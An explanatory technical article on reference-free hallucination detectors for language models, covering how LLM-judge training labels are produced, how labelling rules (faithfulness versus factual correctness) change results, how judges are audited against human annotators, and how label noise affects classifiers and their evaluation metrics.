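# Reference-free hallucination detectors trained on LLM-generated labels and tested against human annotation

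## What reference-free detection is and how its classifiers are trained

A reference-free hallucination detector estimates whether a language model's answer is false without consulting a correct answer, a source document or a database of facts. Many of these detectors are classifiers trained on a large set of answers labeled as hallucinated or not. Labeling by hand is slow, so a second language model often labels the training answers, and people label only the smaller set used to test the detector.

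The word "hallucination" came from computer vision, where it had the positive sense of filling in plausible detail that a blurred image lacks. Researchers working on text adopted it to describe a fault. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee et al., 2022) gives the standard definition as text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

### False, or merely unsupported

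That definition assumes a source, which made sense when the typical task was summarizing a document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the article. One source article covered a London mayoral race without giving the year, and a model's summary added "2016". The year was correct, but under their definition it was still a hallucination. They called such cases factual hallucinations.

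When someone asks a chatbot a question without supplying a source, the meaning of "hallucination" has shifted towards a claim that is false about the world. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes both meanings of the word. It defines a factuality hallucination as one that conflicts with real-world knowledge, and a faithfulness hallucination as one that contradicts the input, the instruction or the response's own logic.

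Some researchers separate hallucination from factuality. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that "hallucination" should mean only output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked a year later where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and it answers "Tokyo". The answer is false, but they would not call it a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data. Conversely, if a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and the user asks where the document places them, the answer "Paris" is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. They make this distinction because teaching a model to decline when unsure prevents inventions but does not correct outdated knowledge. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026)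 also separates hallucination from factuality.

Work on question answering is mostly concerned with falsehoods about the world, but the other meaning of hallucination also enters through the data. A question-answering dataset stores a short correct answer to each question, called the gold answer, and graders compare the model's answer with it. Suppose the gold answer is "Switzerland" and the model writes "Switzerland, at the first Winter Games after the war". The addition is true, but nothing in the gold answer supports it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, identify this as the case where the two labeling rules disagree. The answer is a hallucination under a rule that requires support for every claim, but not under one that counts only contradictions and specific false claims.

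### What "reference-free" excludes

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed reference-free detection as a separate task in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*. Earlier detectors compared a text with a reference, such as the article being summarized or the sentence being translated. A social chatbot or an auto-complete system has no such reference, and finding one may be as hard as writing the correct text.

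A reference-free detector uses no gold answers, source documents, knowledge bases or web searches when it checks an answer. It may still use other information. Some designs draw further answers from the model that wrote the first one, and some read that model's internal numbers. In *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the strictest version the zero-source constraint, under which the detector receives only the text of one question and one answer. They have in mind a news agency or a social media platform that must check text without knowing which model wrote it.

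None of this restricts how the training labels are made, and in practice labelling nearly always uses a reference. Liu and colleagues altered passages from Wikipedia and showed their annotators the original next to the altered text, but the detector gets only the altered text. In a pilot without the originals, the annotators had trouble agreeing. Qin and colleagues had a language model check each training claim with Google Search, which the trained detector does not use. Even under the zero-source constraint, Yang and colleagues derive their training scores from the similarity between an answer and its reference answer. "Reference-free" therefore describes the detector in operation. To build one, researchers still need questions with known answers or some other way of looking up the truth, and the detector has to learn to predict the resulting labels from indirect signs.

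### One question from start to finish

In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model is asked which country hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics and answers "Norway". The Games took place in St. Moritz, Switzerland. The pipeline in *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) would process such a question as follows.

The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Suppose that in ten tries it answers "Norway" four times, "Switzerland" three times, "Austria" twice and "Sweden" once.

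A judge then labels each answer. In this literature, a judge is a language model prompted to decide whether another model's answer is hallucinated. It receives the question, the answer and the gold answer, and returns 1 for hallucinated or 0 for accurate. "Norway" gets a 1. Searching the answer for the gold string takes less compute, but it would reject a correct reply such as "the Swiss resort of St. Moritz", which a judge can accept.

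Next comes a step that makes no use of the gold answer. A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and scores whether one entails the other, contradicts it or is neutral to it. HalluCounter applies such a model to each answer paired with the question, and to each answer paired with every other answer. For answer *i* out of *k*, the average contradiction with the rest is

$$C_i = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}$$

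where *c*ᵢⱼ is the contradiction score between answers *i* and *j*. If the NLI model returned exactly 1 for two different countries and 0 for the same country, each "Norway" would conflict with six of the nine other answers and score 0.67. Each "Switzerland" would conflict with seven and score 0.78. The right answer looks slightly worse than the wrong one. That is no slip in the arithmetic: the number measures how unsteady the model is on this question, and truth enters only so far as unsteadiness goes with error. Urlana and colleagues accordingly describe their detector as assessing whether a model tends to hallucinate on a query, rather than ruling on a single response.

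The researchers then train a classifier, either a set of decision trees or a small language model, on many questions. It learns to predict the judge's 1s and 0s from these scores, sometimes together with the text of the question and answer. Once trained, the classifier doesn't need the gold answers.

For the final test, human annotators replace the LLM judge. They receive questions from outside the training set, each with the gold answer and the model's response, and mark each response as hallucinated or not. The detector classifies the same responses without the gold answers, and the researchers compare its output with the human labels. A poor result can occur because the classifier failed to reproduce the judge's labels or because those labels differed from human ones.

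### What the classifier can work from

Agreement among several answers is the best-known signal for models that reveal nothing but text. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, introduced the method on a simple idea: if a model has knowledge of a subject, repeated answers should tell the same story, and invented details should vary from one answer to the next. They drew 20 extra samples per passage. In the NLI version, the score of a sentence *r* was its average probability of contradiction with the *N* samples *S*¹ to *S*ᴺ:

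$$S_{\text{NLI}}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r, S^n)$$

SelfCheckGPT needs no training labels because it uses the average agreement among a model's sampled answers directly as its hallucination score. HalluCounter feeds similar averages to a classifier. In both methods, agreement can't reveal an error that the model repeats in every sample, such as wrongly answering "Norway" ten times out of ten.

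A detector with access to the model's workings can use them instead. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Manakul and colleagues explain that "footballer" should get a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", the probabilities may be spread thinly over many professions, and whichever word the model produces is more likely to be wrong. A detector can average the negative logarithm of the chosen tokens' probabilities over a sentence, or compute the entropy, which is high when the distribution is flat. Other detectors train on hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model derives those probabilities. Companies that sell access to a model often withhold both the probabilities and the hidden states. Qin and colleagues also object that, for long answers, a token probability reflects confidence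 in a particular wording, so the same claim in other words would get a different number.

The remaining approach uses only the text itself. Researchers can fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on labelled examples, to classify a claim as "True" or "False". Such a detector works on output from any source and needs no extra samples. It can rely only on the knowledge stored in the detector model and on patterns of phrasing that distinguish hallucinated answers in the training data.

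### Why people train on judge labels

The main reason is cost. Liu and colleagues called human annotation of their roughly one million altered passages "prohibitively expensive". They paid 15 cents per judgment and collected 71,226 judgments on 12,719 items, from at least four people per item. That comes to about 84 cents an item before overhead, or some $840,000 for the full million at the same rate. They discarded the items on which annotators reached no consensus, which left 10,954. Maynez and colleagues also cited cost as a reason for sampling 500 articles from a test set of more than 11,000.

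A classifier needs far more examples than such budgets allow, so researchers usually train on machine-made data and test on data carefully annotated by people. In *HAD*, for instance, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained on about 90,000 synthetic samples and annotated 2,248 for testing. An LLM judge makes it affordable to label a training set of answers that models really gave, but its labels can be wrong.

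### Scoring a detector on 100 answers

*HalluCounter* marks whole answers, *SelfCheckGPT* marks sentences, and *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) marks single tokens. The arithmetic is the same for all three. For example, if human annotators marked 40 of 100 answers as hallucinated and 60 as correct, the base rate, or share of hallucinated answers, is 0.40. The detector gives each answer one of four possible scores and flags those that score above a chosen threshold, here 0.5.

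| Detector's score | Hallucinated (human label) | Correct (human label) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 13 |
| **Flagged, total** | **32 true positives** | **18 false positives** |
| 0.3 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 22 |
| **Passed, total** | **8 false negatives** | **42 true negatives** |
| All answers | 40 | 60 |

The four totals in bold make up the confusion matrix, and several measures follow from them directly.

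- Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated: 32 of 50, or 0.64.
- Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags: 32 of 40, or 0.80.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), which is 0.71. The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low.
- Balanced accuracy takes the accuracy on hallucinated answers (0.80, the same as recall) and the accuracy on correct answers (42 of 60, or 0.70) and averages them: 0.75. A constant classifier, which gives every answer the same output, gets 0.5.

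All of these change if the owner moves the threshold. Two other measures evaluate the scores across every possible threshold. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random correct one, with ties counting half. The table has 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. The hallucinated answer scores higher in 1,925 of them, counting each tie as half a pair, so the AUROC is 0.80. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the base rate.

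Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. To calculate it, we lower the threshold one score at a time and weight the precision at each step by the recall gained there. Flagging only the answers with a score of 0.9 gives a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.50. Adding those at 0.6 brings precision to 0.64 and recall to 0.80. Adding those at 0.3 makes 75 flagged answers, 37 of them hallucinated, for a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.925. At the last step the detector flags everything, and precision equals the base rate, 0.40. The weighted sum is 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.64 × 0.30 + 0.49 × 0.125 + 0.40 × 0.075, or 0.68. Chance level is the base rate rather than 0.5, so the same average precision can be well above chance on one dataset and no better than chance on another. In the data that Manakul and colleagues collected, annotators found inaccuracies in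 1,392 of 1,908 sentences, so a detector that scored those sentences at random would reach an average precision of about 0.73.

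## Writing the labelling rule and checking the judge against people

The human labels used to compute the scores above and the judge's labels used to train a classifier are both treated as correct. Both depend on a rule for what counts as a hallucination, which someone has to write before the labelling starts.

### Two rules behind the same 1 and 0

Valjakka and colleagues give a formula for each of the two rules in common use. Let *a* be the model's answer, *R* the gold answers that the dataset stores for the question, and *c* any one claim in the answer. The notation *R* ⊨ *c* means that the gold answers support claim *c*, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that they contradict it. Under reference faithfulness, the label is

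$$y_{\text{faith}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R \not\models c \text{ for at least one } c \text{ in } a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A single claim without support in the gold answers makes the whole answer a hallucination. Under factual correctness, the label is

$$y_{\text{fact}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if at least one } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \models \neg c \text{, or is checkable and false}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

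Lack of support is no longer enough. A checkable claim is a specific one, such as a date, a name or a number. For the question about the 1948 Winter Olympics, with the gold answer "Switzerland", the rules give these labels:

| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0 | 0 |
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| Switzerland, in Geneva | 1 | 1 |
| Switzerland, in St. Moritz | 1 | 0 |

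They differ only on the last answer, which adds something true. This matters because chat models often elaborate rather than reply in one word.

Faithfulness to the reference is the usual labelling rule in this field, even for short answers. The rule suits summaries better, because a source article should support everything in its summary, whereas a one-word gold answer isn't meant to contain everything true about its subject. Valjakka and colleagues examined how five detector papers labelled short answers. Four measured the similarity between the answer and the gold answer, and one prompted GPT-4 to decide whether the two meant the same. None of these procedures checks whether what an answer adds to the gold answer is true.

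Neither formula checks whether the gold answer is correct. If the gold answer is out of date, both formulas give a 1 to a true answer that contradicts it.

### Nine hundred answers and a measure of agreement

To see how much the choice of rule matters, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a popular misconception). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, checking the gold answer first, then Wikipedia or a web search if the gold answer did not settle a claim. By these labels, the hallucination rate was 72% on HotpotQA and about 30% on each of the other two datasets.

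A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 of them, or 90.3%. How good that is depends on how often two people would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each labeller assigned 1s and 0s at their usual rate without looking at the answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.88.

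The adjustment matters most when one class dominates. Suppose that 970 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated. A judge that marks every answer as hallucinated agrees with the human labels 97% of the time, but its kappa is 0. A second judge correctly labels 960 of the 970 hallucinated answers and 10 of the 30 correct ones, so it also agrees 97% of the time. Its expected agreement is 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.951, which gives a kappa of 0.39. This judge does better than chance but still mislabels two thirds of the correct answers. If half the answers were hallucinated and the judge marked half of them as hallucinated, 97% agreement would give a kappa of 0.94.

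### What one change of rule does

Seven LLM judges labelled the 900 answers under a faithfulness prompt and again under a factual-correctness prompt. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as any claim that the gold answer contradicts or does not support, and it forbids outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt states that a detail's absence from the gold answer is not in itself a contradiction, and it includes a decision tree for applying the rule.

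The results below are for Mistral-7B's 300 answers, of which the annotator marked 153 as hallucinated and 147 as correct. A false alarm is a correct answer that the judge marks as hallucinated, and a miss is a hallucinated answer that the judge marks as correct.

| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: kappa | False alarms / misses | Factual prompt: kappa | False alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 | 144 / 0 | 0.62 | 40 / 17 |
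| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 | 117 / 2 | 0.63 | 32 / 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 | 72 / 19 | 0.60 | 23 / 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 28 / 18 | 0.71 | 24 / 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 | 60 / 33 | 0.50 | 15 / 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 | 89 / 28 | 0.43 | 34 / 52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.28 | 65 / 43 | 0.22 | 2 / 117 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers. It agreed with the annotator on 52% of answers, when 51% would be expected by chance. With the same answers, judge and human labels, the other prompt removed 104 of the 144 false alarms but added 17 misses.

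GPT-5.4 was told to flag unsupported claims, and most of those 144 answers probably contained some, so this evidence doesn't show that it is a bad judge. Valjakka and colleagues note that the false alarms are errors only by the standard of factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7's results barely changed between prompts, apparently because it was already applying something close to factual correctness when the prompt defined faithfulness. That could be a fault for someone who wanted faithfulness labels. The study has no human labels for faithfulness, so it can't show which judge followed that prompt better, and Valjakka and colleagues don't settle on a reason for the difference.

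All seven judges missed more hallucinations on these answers under the factual-correctness rule, with GPT-5-mini's misses rising from 2 to 24. A likely reason is that a judge applying faithfulness flags every addition, so it catches the false ones without having to recognize them as false. Under factual correctness, it has to tell true additions from false ones, and the gold answer usually doesn't help. The judge then relies on its own stored knowledge, as a detector might.

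This can fail badly with the smallest judges. Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 hallucinated answers under the factual-correctness prompt. But it and the other six judges had all passed a preliminary check of that prompt on six simple cases, including a refusal and a correct answer with a true addition, so a handful of invented examples is evidently a poor test of how a judge will treat real answers.

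The two prompts also differ in length and layout, so the rule might not explain the difference in results. The researchers therefore wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual-correctness prompt, then ran GPT-5-mini with all four prompts on all 900 answers.

| Rule | Short prompt: kappa (false alarms / misses) | Structured prompt: kappa (false alarms / misses) |
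|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 (266 / 13) | 0.31 (317 / 15) |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 (60 / 67) | 0.74 (56 / 60) |

Changing the rule from faithfulness to factual correctness raised kappa by 0.31 with short prompts and by 0.43 with structured ones. Adding structure made little difference under factual correctness and lowered kappa under faithfulness, presumably because the judge applied the strict rule more strictly. A longer third prompt with extra rules for edge cases did not consistently improve on the factual-correctness prompt. The useful part of the factual-correctness prompt is the sentence or two that separates "missing" from "contradicted".

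A further experiment tested whether elaborations caused the false alarms. It used 140 answers that both annotators had marked as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol reduced each one to its core answer solely by deleting words. Asked which city the River Yarra flows through, for example, a model had answered Melbourne and added that it is the capital of the state of Victoria. The cut version kept only the city. People then checked the cut versions without seeing the judge's labels and discarded two that had lost the core answer.

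GPT-5-mini with the faithfulness prompt flagged 52.9% of the remaining 138 answers in their original form and 23.2% after the cuts. Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, and four went from passed to flagged. Elaboration therefore explains more than half of these false alarms, but not the other 28, which the judge still flagged when little more than the core answer remained.

### How to audit a judge

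Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking the judge's labels against people's on a small set before using it to label a large one. The small set has to come from the answers the judge will label, and each domain needs its own sample. On Llama-3-8B's answers, GPT-5-mini with the factual-correctness prompt reached a kappa of 0.82 on HotpotQA and 0.81 on TriviaQA, but only 0.56 on TruthfulQA. The pooled kappa of 0.76 overstates agreement on TruthfulQA and slightly understates it on the other two.

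Annotators should label the sample under the written rule without seeing the judge's labels, and at least two of them should label some of the same answers. The judge's labels are then compared with the human ones in a confusion matrix, as was done earlier for a detector. The matrix gives the false-positive rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge flags, and the false-negative rate, which is the share of hallucinated answers that it passes. For GPT-5.4 on Mistral-7B's answers, the change of prompt lowered the false-positive rate from 98% to 27% but raised the false-negative rate from 0% to 11%.

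Reporting both rates is better than reporting agreement or kappa alone, because agreement and kappa can change with the base rate even when the judge's error rates don't. A judge that errs on 5% of correct answers and 5% of hallucinated ones has a kappa of 0.90 when half the answers are hallucinated and 0.51 when 97% are. Someone comparing the two kappas would wrongly conclude that the judge is much worse in the second domain.

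The audit should report the direction of the judge's errors separately. The simplest measure is the number of false alarms minus the number of misses, divided by the number of answers. This is the amount by which the judge overstates or understates the hallucination rate. A judge can score zero and still be inaccurate. With the longest prompt, GPT-5-nano made 24 false alarms and 24 misses on 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, so it got the overall hallucination rate exactly right while mislabelling 48 answers.

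Small samples give imprecise estimates of these rates. If the judge flags 8 of 100 correct answers, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 4% to 15%. In a domain where 97% of answers are hallucinated, a random sample of 200 contains about six correct ones, which is too few to estimate the false-positive rate usefully. *HalluCounter* checked its judge in a pilot of 500 examples.

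### An audit with 95% agreement

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, trained detectors on hidden states with labels from a GPT-5 mini judge. They worried that such a detector might learn the judge's quirks instead of factual error. They could not feasibly label their own models' answers by hand at the scale they needed, so they audited the judge on 2,000 samples from TruthfulQA, which comes with human labels.

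GPT-5 mini first compared each answer with the gold answer. If it marked an answer as hallucinated, it judged that answer again from its own knowledge, without the gold answer. The researchers discarded any answer it judged correct the second time, which left 1,853 answers.

| | Human label: incorrect | Human label: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucinated | 869 | 83 |
| Judge: factual | 4 | 897 |

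The judge agreed with the human labels on 1,766 of the 1,853 answers (95.3%), with a kappa of 0.91. It missed 4 of 873 incorrect answers, a false-negative rate of 0.5%, and flagged 83 of 980 correct ones, a false-positive rate of 8.5%. Nearly all its errors were therefore false positives. Fujikawa and Sato say these were typically correct answers that were hedged or incompletely phrased.

Discarding 147 answers may make the result look somewhat better than it is. The judge had flagged all of them on the first pass. Before they were discarded, its agreement with the human labels was between 88.3%, if all 147 were correct, and 95.7%, if all were incorrect. In the first case, its false-positive rate was 20%. The human labels for these answers would settle the exact figure, but the published matrix leaves them out. Discarding answers on which the two passes conflict is a reasonable way to clean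 a training set, but an audit should still count them.

Even if the 8.5% false-positive rate is accurate, its effect on the labels depends on how common hallucinations are in the dataset. In the audit, nearly half the answers were incorrect, so 91% of the judge's hallucination labels were right. If only 5% of 1,000 answers were hallucinated, the judge would catch nearly all of those 50 but also flag about 80 of the 950 correct ones. More than 60% of its hallucination labels would then be wrong, although agreement would still be 92%.

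The audit's result also doesn't carry over directly to other answers on the same benchmark. Valjakka and colleagues tested the same judge model on TruthfulQA questions, with their better prompt, and found kappas between 0.48 and 0.66 depending on which model had written the answers. Their judge labelled new answers from small models, and nearly two thirds of the TruthfulQA answers were cut off at the length limit. They also used different prompts and annotators, and they kept the awkward cases. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, so an audit's figure applies only to the prompt, answers and filtering that produced it.

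### Judging without a gold answer

Fujikawa and Sato warn that their 95.3% figure does not cover LongFact, the one dataset in their study without gold answers. Its prompts call for long factual accounts of a subject, and GPT-5 mini had to label these from memory, without a reference or web search.

The paper's own counts support the warning. On TruthfulQA, the judge flags 8.5% of correct answers and nearly all incorrect ones, so at those rates it would flag at least 8.5% of any set of answers. But the training labels mark only 35 of the 981 long LongFact answers from Llama-3.3-70B (3.6%) as hallucinated, so at least one of these rates must be different there. Either the judge raises fewer false alarms on long answers or it misses more errors, and there is no way to tell which without human labels.

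Another of their results is uncertain for a similar reason. Under LongFact's original prompts, the judge marked 84% and 73% of the answers from two instruction-tuned models as hallucinated. When the researchers added a request for a set length and a numbered list of aspects, the rates dropped to 12% and 15%. They attribute the drop to a change in what the models wrote, which is plausible, but some of it could also come from the judge being more lenient toward well-organized answers.

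Agreement between the two passes doesn't show that a label is correct either. On SQuAD, where the first pass used gold answers and the second did not, the researchers discarded between 18% and 25% of answers because the passes conflicted. On LongFact they discarded between 1% and 7%. They point out that both LongFact passes draw on the same stored knowledge, so they conflict less often. If that knowledge is wrong, both passes can produce the same wrong label.

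Ordinary conversations have no gold answers. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, built a test set, AuthenHallu, from people's chats with language models in 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two exchanges and dropped unsafe ones. They also left out groups of conversations mostly about writing stories or code, because such output is hard to mark as true or false. They chose 400 typical conversations from the rest, which gave 800 question-response pairs. Human annotators marked 251 of the pairs (31.4%) as hallucinated. The share was 60% for mathematics and number problems.

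Ren and colleagues then tested off-the-shelf LLMs as detectors on these pairs, with no retrieval or other help, and found that even advanced models didn't perform well enough for real use. The judge in this test has a harder job than one given the gold answer, and it also has to match a broader labelling rule. Of the 251 hallucinations, 157 conflict with facts, 85 with the user's request and 9 with the response's own content. When one user asked how to make amphetamines and got a short description of the drug, the annotators labelled the response a hallucination because it didn't answer the question. Under Valjakka and colleagues' factual-correctness rule, an accurate but irrelevant description would get a 0. A judge prompted to look only for factual errors could therefore disagree with many of AuthenHallu's labels even if it were right about every fact.

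### String overlap as a source of labels

Many published results on detectors use labels that didn't come from an LLM judge. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examined the most common substitute, ROUGE-L, a score first developed for evaluating summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. It then calculates the fraction of each text that the sequence covers and combines the two fractions into an F1 score. Researchers label an answer as hallucinated when its score against the gold answer falls below a threshold, often 0.3.

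The River Yarra answer is labelled "hallucinated" even though it contains the gold answer, "Melbourne". It has 19 words and the shared run is one word long, so precision is 1/19, recall is 1 and the score is 0.10. In general, a reply of *n* words that includes a one-word gold answer scores 2/(*n* + 1), so every reply of six words or more falls below 0.3, even if it is correct.

Janiak and colleagues had three human annotators label each of 200 Mistral-7B answers to questions that people had typed into Google.

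| Label source | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 |

ROUGE-L and the judge both caught nearly all the hallucinations, but 60% of the answers that ROUGE-L flagged were not hallucinations. For the judge, the figure was lower but still considerable, at 26%. The researchers chose the 200 answers to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so the sample is good for comparing the two but unsuitable for estimating how often either one errs on ordinary data.

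Whether ROUGE-L mainly misses hallucinations or raises false alarms depends on the threshold. When Valjakka and colleagues tuned the threshold to fit their human labels, it settled between 0.03 and 0.07, and misses became the main problem. On Mistral-7B's answers there were 81 misses and 12 false alarms. At a threshold that low, a wrong answer can pass by sharing a few incidental words with the gold one. Kappa stayed between 0.35 and 0.47 across the three models, so the method was still inadequate after tuning. They also tried an NLI model, applying the faithfulness rule in its strictest form by labelling a reply "hallucinated" whenever the gold answer failed to entail all of it. The model flagged nearly everything, and its kappa never rose above 0.06.

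Bad labels also distort the ranking of detectors. Janiak and colleagues scored detectors that need no training, first against ROUGE-L labels and then against the judge's. On Mistral-7B's answers to the Google questions, a detector based on token probabilities fell from an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.58. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread, fell from 0.84 to 0.73. The paper's abstract gives the first drop as 45.9%, which is relative to the lower score. Relative to the higher score, the more usual base, the drop is 31%. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, however, both detectors did better against the judge's labels.

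Length explains much of this. ROUGE-L gave nearly every answer longer than 100 tokens a score below 0.3, so a detector that reacts to length will appear to find hallucinations. Janiak and colleagues showed this by repeating the sentences in Mistral-7B's answers. Four repetitions raised AUROC on the Google questions from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the content.

This artefact is hard to remove because long answers do seem to contain more errors. When the researchers prompted a model for longer replies, accuracy by the judge's labels fell from 70% to 60%. Averaging the length of Mistral-7B's sampled answers gave a mean AUROC of 0.71 against those labels, close to the 0.73 of semantic entropy. Some of this link between length and error could still come from the judge, because a judge that leans towards faithfulness will flag long answers for their elaborations. Separating real errors from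 judge bias requires human labels on answers of varied length.

### When the model declines to answer

It is not obvious whether "I am not sure" should be labelled "hallucinated" or "correct". Valjakka and colleagues label it 0 (not hallucinated) because it makes no false claim. Janiak and colleagues count a refusal as a hallucination, in both their human labels and their judge's. The same sentence therefore has opposite labels in two datasets with careful human annotation.

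If a model often declines to answer, the treatment of refusals can greatly change the share of answers labelled as hallucinations. Suppose 1,000 answers include 500 that are right, 300 that are wrong and 200 refusals. The base rate is 0.50 if refusals count as hallucinations, 0.30 if they count as correct, and 0.375 if the researchers leave them out. Refusals are also easy to recognize from a few stock phrases. Under either of the first two rules, a detector can raise its AUROC considerably by picking up on those phrases, without getting any better at finding false statements.

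It is safest to record refusals as a third category and report results with and without them. Janiak and colleagues' judge and annotators used three categories, "correct", "incorrect" and "refuse", but the researchers then merged the last two. Some gold answers in TruthfulQA are also refusals, such as "I have no comment". Valjakka and colleagues' longest prompt includes a rule that any confident, specific answer to such a question is a hallucination.

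The factual-correctness rule also gives a 0 to vague answers that make no checkable claims, even if they are useless. That is defensible for a detector of false claims, but users who want to know whether a question was properly answered need a different label.

### How far to trust the human labels

In every study here, the human label that the audit treats as the truth is a judgment another person might have made differently. Valjakka and colleagues measured all their judges against one annotator's labels. They used a second annotator's labels only to estimate reliability, and the two annotators did not settle their 29 disagreements. The annotators also did not record how often they had to search outside the gold answer. Their kappa was 0.69 on TruthfulQA, lower than on the other datasets, but with about 100 answers per dataset the difference may be due to chance.

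Agreement also weakens as answers get longer. In the same study, 258 of the 900 answers were cut off at the length limit, and the annotators labelled them as they stood. On complete answers, the second annotator's kappa with the first was 0.83, and three judges came close to it under the factual-correctness prompt: Claude Opus 4.7 (0.81), GPT-5-mini (0.80) and GPT-5.4 (0.79). On truncated answers, the second annotator's kappa fell to 0.75, while those judges' fell to between 0.53 and 0.58. Length also mattered among complete answers, where the same three judges disagreed with the first annotator on 4–5% of those up to 32 tokens long and 18–19% of those with 96 tokens or more. On short factual answers, a large model with the right prompt is therefore about as good a stand-in for the first annotator as the second annotator was, but it is clearly worse on long ones.

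People agree even less when they label real conversations. On the first half of AuthenHallu, three annotators with a background in language models reached a multi-rater kappa of 0.59. When Ren and colleagues scored the annotators against one another as if each were a detector, the average F1 was 0.74. A judge with an F1 of 0.74 on those conversations would therefore agree with a person about as well as people agree with each other. The lead annotator settled the disagreements in the first half, but a single annotator labelled all 200 conversations in the second, so half of the benchmark's labels were not checked against anyone else's.

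## What wrong labels do to the classifier and to its test score

An audit measures a judge's error rates, but the harm also depends on which answers the judge mislabels. The same share of wrong training labels can barely affect a detector, shift its threshold, or train it to flag the wrong answers. Wrong labels in a test set can lower or raise a detector's score.

### Random flips, class-conditional noise and example-dependent noise

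Machine learning research calls label errors noise and classifies them by what affects the chance of an error. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) distinguishes three kinds. With random flips, every label is equally likely to be wrong. In class-conditional noise, the chance of an error depends only on the true class. For example, a judge might flag 8.5% of correct answers and miss 0.5% of hallucinated ones, with every answer in a class equally likely to be mislabeled. In example-dependent noise, the chance also varies among answers of the same class, and may be higher for long or hedged answers, for example.

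LLM judges are more likely to mislabel some examples than others, even within the same class. When Valjakka and colleagues cut the elaborations out of correct answers, GPT-5-mini's false-positive rate under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Class-conditional noise, which assumes a single error rate for each class, is therefore a simplification, but it is the best place to start because its effects follow exactly from those two rates.

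### Why the ranking can survive while the threshold moves

Let η(*x*) be the probability that answer *x* is hallucinated, given everything the classifier can see. The judge has a false-positive rate *f* and a false-negative rate *m*. It marks an answer as hallucinated either when the answer is hallucinated and the judge catches it, or when the answer is correct and the judge raises a false alarm. The probability of a "hallucinated" label is therefore

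$$\tilde{\eta}(x) = (1-m)\,\eta(x) + f\,(1-\eta(x)) = f + (1-f-m)\,\eta(x)$$

A classifier trained on the judge's labels learns this noisy probability instead of the true one. As long as *f* + *m* is below 1, the noisy probability is a rising linear function of the true one, so an answer that is more likely to be hallucinated is also more likely to be labeled hallucinated. With enough data, a flexible enough classifier therefore ranks answers in the same order as if every label had been right.

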